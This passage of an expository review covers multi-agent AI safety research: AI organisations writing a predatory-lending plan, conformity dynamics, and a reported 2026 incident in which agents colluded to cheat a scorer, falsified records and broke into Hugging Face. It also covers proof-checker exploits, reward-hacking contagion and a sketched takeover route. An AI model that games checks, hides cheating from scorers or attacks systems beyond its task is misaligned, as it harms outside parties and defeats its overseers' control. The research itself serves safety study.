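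Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Hammond and his co-authors trained one model on American driving conventions, which tell drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which tell them to move left. Each model had learned a good rule, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in only 2.

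Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and it ranges from war to overfishing. In one experiment, groups of AI agents had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. With the best of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and this raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations. The algorithms had probably learned not to undercut each other, which benefited station owners at drivers' expense.

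The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Agents may have private information, or may be unable to make promises that others trust. Small changes in the connections between agents may change how the whole group behaves. Competition may favour undesirable traits, and agents that adapt to one another may create feedback loops. Groups may also develop goals or abilities that no member has, and they give attackers new vulnerabilities to exploit.

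Hammond and his co-authors expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. They think conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want. A taxonomy can't show how often well-behaved agents form a badly behaved group, but three studies from 2026 provide some evidence.

### A consultancy staffed by copies of Claude

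In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations", groups of agents with different roles and a common goal. The single agents and the organisations ran on the same model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the main results), so the model itself can't explain the difference between them.

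Ten of the tasks were for a consultancy. Each began with a client's request, modelled on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. This was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations that it had charged minority borrowers more. In the organisations, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to simulate their discussion before writing.

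Seven AI models from different developers scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The business score rewarded specific plans that would quickly make or save money. The ethics score used Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and covered matters such as discrimination and privacy. The researchers then converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

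The other two tasks were for a software team, and the researchers could score them by running the finished program. One program had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection, aiming for as many views as possible. False articles in the collection tended to get more views, and the program's ethics score depended on the proportion of false articles among the 50. The other program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home. Its ethics score depended on the proportion of sepsis cases it missed.

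On average, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In the loan task, which Shen and colleagues describe in a shorter account on Anthropic's alignment blog, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The organisation proposed finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, offering them loans that led to refinancing after 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

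Single agents refused more often, and refusals received very high ethics scores, but this explains only about a fifth of the difference. Excluding refusals reduced the ethics gap on the consultancy tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original scale. Human raters who didn't know where the proposals came from also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38. But only one person rated each proposal, and the raters weren't experts in ethics.

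The claim that organisations are more effective is weaker. Proposals lost points on the business rubric for replacing the client's problem with a more ethical one, so the business and ethics scores were partly opposed by design. The rubric also covered only the next three months. A bank that later had to pay a fine like Countrywide's might have done better with the single agent.

### How objections disappeared

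Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, usually just did those jobs. Some ignored emails from the objectors and then stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore heard mostly from agents willing to help. Other agents noticed the problem but were too accommodating, and added warnings to a harmful plan they could have rejected.

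The software team had a similar problem. In one run, an agent wrote documentation saying that the news program would keep misinformation low, while another wrote a formula that ranked articles higher if they seemed more likely to be false. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent. Neither met the client's requirement of less than 5%.

This looks more like a programming error than a decision to spread false news. In another run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation, apparently without noticing the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work if it passed. No agent tracked whether the whole program still met its ethical goal.

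These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts. A stronger test would remove a suspected cause and see whether the gap closed. The closest experiment to this compared 90 consultancies that had 3 to 16 agents each and different rules about who could email whom. These differences had little effect, which is slightly surprising if lost messages caused much of the problem. The proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more. Adding even a few made proposals less ethical without a matching improvement in business value.

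### The same tasks with a better model

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent. The table shows how far the organisations' average ethics score was below the single agents' score.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
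| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The ethics gap between single agents and organisations almost disappeared on 11 of the 12 tasks, taking the consultancy tasks together, and so did the organisations' business advantage. On the news task, the new model raised the ethics scores of both single agents and organisations by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same.

The figures also give some support to the single-system view, because one model upgrade more than made up for the damage from grouping agents, at least on average. On the news task, an organisation running on Opus 4.5 scored about 0.07 higher on ethics than a single agent running on Opus 4.1. It lost 0.14 from being a group but gained 0.21 from the better model. On the other tasks, the newer organisations scored about the same as the older single agents.

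A calculation shows how a small improvement in each member could have such a large effect. Suppose eight agents each have a 90% chance of rejecting a harmful request, and the organisation goes ahead unless all eight reject it. If their decisions are independent, the organisation goes ahead 57% of the time, compared with 10% for a single agent. If better training raises each agent's chance of rejecting the request to 99%, those figures fall to 8% and 1%, and the gap between the organisation and a single agent shrinks from 47 percentage points to 7.

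Changing the rule would help even more. If any of the original eight agents could veto the request, the organisation would go ahead only once in 100 million cases. That figure is far too low for copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. If all eight copies always made the same decision, the organisation would go ahead 10% of the time under either rule. Still, the example shows why it can help both to train the members better and to let any member who objects stop the work.

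Averages also hide rare failures. Even with Opus 4.5, organisations produced a few very unethical proposals on two tasks, one about a car plant and one about an election. These matter more if a single bad decision could be disastrous.

Results with other models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4, like Opus 4.1, showed a large gap between single agents and organisations. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both got low ethics scores, so the gap was small. Agents running on GPT-5 mini often failed to format their emails correctly, which made the organisations less effective. A group can only be much worse than its members if the members behave well alone and the group is competent enough to get anything done.

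Groups don't always behave worse than single agents. In *Differences in Alignment Behaviour between Single-Agent and Multi-Agent AI Systems*, agents had to look after survivors of a simulated plane crash. A single agent tended to take command, while teams of three sometimes left important decisions to the survivors. But the teams also contradicted each other about who was still alive, and sometimes presented control as help. Each setup was run only three times, so the differences may be due to chance.

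### When agents follow the majority

An organisation can go wrong because its members see different parts of a problem. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler case, in which every agent sees the same information and is under pressure to agree with the majority.

The experiments usually had 50 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as preferring cats or preferring dogs. At each step, a program picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported and asked it to choose between the two opinions. The agents gave no reasons and had no memory, even of their own previous choice.

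If N_A agents support opinion A and N_B support opinion B, the collective opinion is

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

where N is the number of agents. This is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if they are evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A was close to

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures how much they favour A to begin with. The formula fitted the results for nearly all combinations of nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

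Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, so agents slightly favour A. If the others are evenly split, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split will usually settle on A. But if 45 of the 50 agents support B, then m is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. Support for B therefore grows to about 48 agents and stays there. The dividing line is at about 30 supporters of B. If clearly more than that support B at the start, the group will probably settle on B, even though every agent slightly favours A.

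A group can get stuck like this only if β is more than 1 and h is closer to zero than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When β is 2, this limit is about 0.27. If h were 0.3 in the example, the group would drift back to A even from a large majority for B.

An attacker could also push the group from A to B by adding agents that never change their minds. If z is the number of these stubborn agents for each ordinary agent, the tipping point is

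z = β × (1 − tanh²[β(m* + h)]) − 1

where m* is the opinion of the whole group, including the stubborn agents, at the moment when support for A collapses. In the example, m* is about 0.25 and z is about 0.28. Fifteen stubborn agents would therefore be enough to tip a group of 50, and the group would stay at B after they left. It would take only six stubborn supporters of A to bring the group back, because the ordinary agents favour A anyway.

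The experiments broadly matched this theory. For each model, De Marzo and colleagues started groups on the wrong side of 20 pairs of opinions, and the formula correctly distinguished the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed a group's opinion about whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, but even 225 had no lasting effect on a group's opinion about renewable energy. Groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with the version of Gemini tested and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

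These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it ends up with a different opinion from the one it would reach from an even split. By that definition, a group could be misaligned on a harmless question, such as whether cats are better than dogs. A group that started out favouring a harmful opinion and moved to a harmless one would also be misaligned.

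The agents also knew only what the others supported, and the researchers had turned reasoning off or down in several of the models. Going along with 45 other agents isn't obviously wrong under those conditions. The results would be more worrying if agents also followed a majority into doing something they would normally refuse to do, such as helping with a cyberattack, but the researchers didn't test this.

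One result suggests that better models might not solve the problem. In each of three model families, the larger model tended to follow the majority more than the smaller one, although the difference was large in only one family. This may be because larger models are more sensitive to the other agents' messages.

### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that a group can develop a strong preference even when no agent can see what the majority prefers. In their game, two agents meet at random and each chooses one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five meetings.

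They tested 11 pairs of words with four models. With groups of 24 agents, they saw three kinds of change:

- **Some groups magnified a preference.** Agents that slightly preferred a word at the start settled on it much more often than that preference alone would suggest.
- **Some groups created a preference.** Agents running on GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them usually settled on "African".
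- **Some groups reversed a preference.** Agents running on Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of them tended to settle on "gay".

Group size made a large difference. GPT-4o agents settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and practically every time in groups of 1,000. With Llama 3.1, the preference for "straight" reversed only in groups of six or more.

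In a small group, the result depends a lot on luck, because a word that happens to come up early can quickly spread to everyone. In a large group, the luck averages out, so a slight tendency in how agents react to one another can decide the result. For example, agents might choose either word equally often in their first meeting but be a little quicker to switch to "African" after a mismatch. Testing an agent with no memory of earlier meetings would not reveal this tendency.

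The result became certain at group sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A company that tested ten agents and then deployed 10,000 might therefore see behaviour that never appeared in its tests.

Flint and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not as misalignment with human values. Which word a group uses in this game makes little difference. They also instructed the model to predict what a player would do, partly to avoid triggering its safety training. The results are therefore better evidence about how groups amplify small tendencies than about what well-trained agents would do when the stakes are high.

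### Were the members really aligned?

Opus 4.1 refused to write a predatory lending plan when working alone, but helped with one as part of an organisation. One could say that the group corrupted a well-behaved model, or that the model was never reliably aligned and tests of it working alone had missed the problem.

The two simpler studies support the second description. De Marzo and colleagues could predict a group's behavior from how one agent responded to different majorities. Flint and colleagues asked each model what it would do with every possible memory, and used the answers to simulate groups of any size. Everything the groups did followed from how a single model responded to other agents, so a developer could in principle have discovered the groups' behavior by testing one model.

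But testing an agent on every possible history quickly becomes impractical. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, and with a memory of ten meetings, about 1.4 million. An agent that has spent a week exchanging emails could have read almost anything, so nobody could test every possibility. It would be much easier to run the group and see what it does.

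Some failures also can't be attributed to any one agent. When one agent promised to reduce misinformation and another wrote code that increased it, comparing their work was the easiest way to see the problem. Better training might make each agent more likely to check, but someone would still have to give them access to each other's work and time to compare it.

So the experiments support the weak collective view, that tests of single agents miss some risks. But the results with Opus 4.5 suggest that improving single agents can be a very effective way to reduce those risks, though not on every task.

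### Could failures like these be existential?

A plan for predatory loans could ruin many borrowers, but it is far from an existential risk. The bank had also more or less asked for the plan, so the organisation was closer to an obedient accomplice than to an AI system pursuing its own goal. The single agent did better because it was less obedient.

That could matter for more dangerous requests, because refusals are one of the main things that stop people from using AI to make weapons or attack computer systems. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers got harmful results from safe models by splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. The organisations in their own study split up tasks as a normal way of working, without anyone trying to get round the model's safety training. If the same thing happened with a request for help with a biological weapon, it could contribute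 to a catastrophe. But models may have much firmer limits on weapons than on marketing loans, so the results may not carry over.

The careless reviewers in the software experiment may be more relevant to the single-system view. They let bad work through without any sign of collusion, the obvious danger when AI systems check each other's work. One misaligned agent might not need to recruit the others if they approved its work without looking closely.

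Researchers could test this by hiding a misaligned agent in a group of well-behaved ones, giving the group a dangerous but simulated task, and measuring how often the others stopped it. They would need to use current models and try different rules for reviewing work and raising objections. None of the three studies did this. Their agents also couldn't act on anything outside the experiment, whereas the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could.

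## What do the agent swarms of 2026 show?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

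In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events of 7 to 13 July from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access and free use of its models for the analysis, but did not pay them.

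### How the agents found each other

Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark were accidentally impossible, because no agent could get the flag through the intended flaw. Agents given these tasks had no honest way to pass, so many looked for ways to cheat.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent decided that its task was impossible and left a message asking others for ideas. In the next three hours, 53 agents posted more than 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

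Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way. Most of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around this check, although as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI didn't run one.

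### Coordinators and volunteers

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the board's founder joined. It had a much larger budget, so it could work for much longer. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser of the group's research into cheating. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that started with this organiser.

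It had influence but no real power to command. Other agents sent the remaining nine-tenths of the assignments, and different agents coordinated most of the Hugging Face attack.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file or a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it without permission. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, too little time for anyone to reply.

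The group could answer some of its questions only through experiments that would or might harm the agent running them. For example, an agent could learn something about the scorer by submitting its work, but it would then immediately stop running. Other experiments could ruin the agent's task or crash its run. The main organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and ask them to volunteer. One volunteer was to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others, and it apparently gave in.

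These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, because many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing. The agent that first suggested one of these experiments removed it from its own run minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

### The attack and the veto

On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face. Early the next day it got further into the company's systems, another agent confirmed the result, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board in this period. The share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Coordinators divided the work into "lanes", and new arrivals often picked one without much thought about whether it would help with their own task.

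Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time around 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators think some outside process ended their runs. Activity was already much lower when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. A few held back from particular steps, and one refused to take part. In the clearest example of restraint, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered using it to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It first asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means tricking people to get into a system. The first agent then dropped the idea. The veto apparently came from the agent that had found the Hugging Face login details.

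So the group could stop a member from doing something harmful, but its standards were odd, since it objected to a polite email while breaking into a company's servers. None of the agents alerted a human, and when investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts, they found only three to six cases of an agent considering it. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records. The falsified records they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people.

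### What did the group add?

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even in a very long run. The experiments with volunteers are the best example. An agent that learns something only as it shuts down can't use the information, but its group can if the message gets out, regardless of how capable the members are.

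This is still a judgement, because nobody ran the same agents without the message board. The number of agents makes such judgements harder. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking into Hugging Face by itself. The chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

An agent getting in is therefore weak evidence that working together mattered. The hundreds of agents that followed within hours are stronger evidence.

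The 90% figure is also limited, because it covers only agents that were already active on the board. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, the 1,200 would be 6% of them, and most of those 1,200 had gone looking for a way to cheat. It is unknown what the others would have done if they had found the board.

There is better evidence that no particular agent was essential at the start. Some of these agents had set up another message board five hours before the main one, though it attracted less interest. Later, two agents independently had the idea of personal mailboxes. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar episode from mid-June, when OpenAI agents left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. If someone had removed the founder of the July board, another agent would probably have started one.

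This looks as much like a single model's consistent habit as like one of Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, because the agents that could have replaced the founder were mostly copies of the same model.

### What did the agents have in common?

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The group's aim was also much the same as each member's. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment, 97 gave a wish to learn about the scorer as one of their reasons, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. (An AI tool sorted the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.)

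On the single-system view, one model had a tendency to cheat when it couldn't pass honestly, and OpenAI ran it many times on tasks that nobody could pass honestly. Even the agents' helpfulness towards each other may have come from training. A researcher told the investigators that these agents had learned to collaborate with others in certain cases, and OpenAI trains some of its models in groups. If that explains the volunteers, OpenAI trained the behaviour into the model, although it appeared only when copies of the model interacted.

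The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* takes a position between the two. It treats the attack as a sign that misalignment can be highly correlated, so that when one copy behaves badly, others are likely to follow. A large group could then make a "sudden turn" even if its members had no lasting bad goal. This fits the events of 11 July rather well. The agents all got the same invitation at once through the message board, and their shared model helps explain why almost all of them accepted it.

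A test of one agent might have predicted the cheating, but it would have been much less likely to predict the recruiters, the handover from one organiser to the next, or how quickly hundreds of agents changed plans.

### How far can the account be trusted?

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that it made the swarm seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was. They also couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

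The number of messages and the models involved are fairly solid facts, but the claim that the agents formed a capable organisation relies on interpreting what they wrote. The investigators checked some of it by hand and traced a sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them. The reliance on interpretation affects the collective reading more than the single-system one.

OpenAI set the period under review and could remove confidential material from the published report, though the investigators state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model themselves. Their remit didn't cover how the model came to behave like this in training, which is the question on which the two readings differ most.

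### Halfway to a takeover?

Cotra, speaking only for herself, later gave a much more alarming assessment. She felt that, compared with the cases known six months before, the July attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Most earlier cases of reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading, involved one agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. In the route to takeover she has in mind, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to find it, and draw in newer and more capable models. The company hands more and more of its work to them, and governments come to depend on the same models. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover in that time.

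"More than half" is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring how far the agents' motives and cooperation had moved. The July agents hid their cheating from a scorer but made little effort to hide it from people. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, and their attack faded once many of their runs ended. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a nightmare in which swarms attack banks and hospitals and people can't stop them, but ending the runs and cancelling the stolen logins was enough to stop the July attack.

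One reader of Cotra's assessment doubted that "rogue" was the right word, and suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer helped them do so. This is plausible, but it isn't very reassuring, because Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts the same pattern.

James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University, says in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* that current agents don't work very well as a team in many settings. He was speaking generally, not about this attack. The July agents did often get in each other's way, and most of their larger plans for cheating the scorer failed, but they still got into Hugging Face.

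### Cheats and objectors among 100 mathematicians

In September 2026 six researchers at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a form that a computer can check. Some of the conjectures were simple and others were unsolved. Unlike the OpenAI agents, these were allowed to communicate, and they had a public forum, private messages and a shared library that automatically stored every proof the checking program accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any agent that tried to cheat would get no credit.

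After 57 minutes the agents had solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found that it could make the checking program accept a proof of something trivial in place of the real conjecture. Its fake proofs went into the library, where other agents looking for good ideas found the trick. Within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

Clark gives the researchers' breakdown of how the agents behaved:

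| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and tried to stop it |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed |

Only 14% of the agents cheated, but most of the others didn't know they could. Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 (63%) opposed it.

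Some agents actively opposed the cheating. One worked out what had happened, warned three others in private and announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored order. Another posted on the forum that the whole conference was a sham. Several suggested fixes for the checking program. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the complaints went to an address that nobody read until the run was over. The whistleblowers also had no way to remove fake proofs or punish the cheats. Because each problem closed for good once an agent had solved it, fourteen cheats used up all the problems while the majority was still working honestly.

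This last rule also helps explain the converts, because an honest agent might spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to a fake one. One convert saw that the cheats had got away with it and decided that the threat to withhold credit was a bluff. The honest agents were in a small version of the trap that caught the ten firms.

The pressure in July was different. One OpenAI agent's success didn't hurt the others, so they shared methods freely and some even gave up their own chances of succeeding. Cheating therefore spread through cooperation among the OpenAI agents, whereas it had spread through competition among the Gemini agents. Gemini's copies split into cheats and objectors, so copies of one model don't always act together, which matters for whether to count them as one agent. The OpenAI agents joined the attack almost unanimously, but most of those on the board had already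 decided to cheat, so selection may partly explain the difference.

DeepMind's percentages come from a single run. The Next Web reports that similar behaviour appeared in other runs, which makes a fluke less likely. But the experiment had no control group of agents working alone. One agent found the trick by itself, and it might have faked all 34 proofs without help. The five converts are the clearest sign of group influence, because they refused at first and adopted the trick after watching the others.

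### Does seeing a cheat cause cheating?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) supplies some of the missing control groups. Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test. Most of his 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

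| Agent's situation | Told that code passing the tests counts as accepted? | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | No | 7% |
| Alone | Yes | 44% |
| In a team, no work to see yet | No | 6% |
| In a team, no work to see yet | Yes | 33% |
| In a team, can see an accepted cheat | Yes | 94% |

Much of the difference between the 7% cheating rate in the first row and the 94% rate in the last comes from one sentence in the instructions rather than from joining a team. That sentence also had a large effect on agents working alone. But in an experiment that changed only what the agents could see, one accepted cheat still raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

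Much of this weakness doesn't seem to depend on having another agent, though. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate. A developer could therefore have found most of the weakness by testing one agent with a file containing the cheat.

His results suggest another reason why DeepMind's whistleblowers failed. A warning from an honest teammate cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84 when nobody had yet marked the cheat as accepted. Once the record showed it as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. DeepMind's library contained only accepted proofs, so its whistleblowers' warnings always came after the cheat had been accepted.

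In networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after one planted cheat. But when the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

### When one cheat becomes many

Other models can react very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small models until they cheated on coding tests, then showed the small models' work on other problems to 14 ordinary models. When shown ten examples from the more influential small model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77%, Claude Opus 5 17% and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. Some models may have abstained only because they couldn't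 make the cheat work, but that is unlikely for a model as capable as GPT-5.5.

Cheating could also continue after the agent that started it had left. Hu and colleagues passed work down a chain of agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's output. The cheating often persisted on hard problems, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of cheating became more common along the chain. Later agents also added more persuasive excuses to the code.

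They analyse the spread much as one would analyse an infection. Suppose each agent looks at k pieces of accepted work, and a small share of these are cheats. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the k, and u the chance that it succeeds honestly when it sees none. If agents never cheat without an example, the share of cheats in accepted work is multiplied at each step by roughly

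R = k × θ / u

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is about 0.6 when agents can solve 80% of the problems honestly, and 2.5 when they can solve only 20%. R is higher on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. If a task is impossible, any accepted work that an agent can copy must be a cheat.

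θ depends largely on the model, k on how people connect the agents, and u on both the model and the tasks. The July swarm had a persistent model, a board that let each agent see many others' work, and a large number of impossible tasks. Because the terms multiply, a change in any one could decide whether cheating spreads, which makes it hard to blame either the model or the group alone. But the formula covers only copying. It leaves out assignments, promises and pressure to volunteer, the parts of the July attack that look most like an organisation.

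### What would a fair comparison have to show?

To separate the two readings of the July attack, researchers would need to repeat something like it in a sealed simulation, with the same model, tasks, tools, instructions and total computing power for three sets of agents:

- **Isolated agents** would work alone, with no news of what the others had found.
- **Informed agents** would also work alone, but each would receive a file of the discoveries that a connected group had made, with no sign that other agents existed.
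- **Connected agents** would be able to talk to each other.

If isolated agents attacked outside systems about as often as connected ones and got about as far, the single-system view would be right about this kind of incident. If informed agents did as much damage as connected ones, the group would matter mainly as a source of information, and developers could look for the danger by testing one agent with the right file. The collective view would be right only if connected agents did clearly more damage than informed ones, which would mean that the agents' requests, promises and division of labour were dangerous in themselves.

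Each set would need many agents and many repeats. The researchers should compare how many agents join an attack and how far it gets, since with enough attempts at least one agent in every set will probably do something bad. They would also need to repeat the test with solvable tasks, and with a version of the model that hadn't learned to collaborate. If the attack happened only when agents were connected and their tasks were impossible, both readings would be right about a necessary cause.

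The gap between connected and informed agents would also have to persist when the model changes, and the gap in Shen and colleagues' consultancies mostly did not.

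## When is a group of AI systems one agent?

The single-system view already covers the attack on Hugging Face if the swarm behind it was one misaligned agent running in many places. If the swarm was hundreds of agents, the attack looks more like evidence for the collective view. The question of whether a group is one agent or many also arises for a patchwork AGI and for any alliance between AI systems from different makers.

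People already treat some groups as agents when they talk about what a company wants or what a government believes, and this often lets them predict the group's behaviour well. A group agent is a group whose behaviour is best explained by beliefs and goals of its own, distinct from those of its members. The most influential argument that such groups exist comes from *Group Agency* (2011), a book by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit.

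### How a group can believe what its members don't

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have beliefs about how things are, goals for how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on those beliefs in pursuit of those goals. None of this requires a brain, so robots and organisations can qualify as well as people. List describes group agents as a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics.

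A group can work together without being one agent. When workers go on strike, each worker is still a separate agent, even though they all want the same thing and achieve it together. A company is different because economists can't easily explain its behaviour without attributing aims to the company itself. Its directors may disagree bitterly about those aims, but the company is still one agent as long as it acts on them as a whole.

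List and Pettit argue that a group's beliefs are not just whatever most of its members believe. Their argument rests on a problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three AI agents have to decide whether a database is safe to delete. They agree that it is safe only if there is a backup (P) and nobody is using the database (Q).

| | There is a backup (P) | Nobody is using it (Q) | Safe to delete (P and Q) |
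|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority isn't, because it accepts P and Q separately while rejecting "P and Q". A group that needs a consistent view on all three questions must therefore hold at least one view that most of its members reject. If the agents vote on P and Q separately and then draw the conclusion, they delete the database even though two of them think deleting it is unsafe, whereas they keep it if they vote only on the conclusion.

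With a third condition, the group can act on a view that none of its members holds. Suppose the owner must also have approved the deletion, and each agent doubts a different condition. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so the group deletes a database that all three agents think it should keep.

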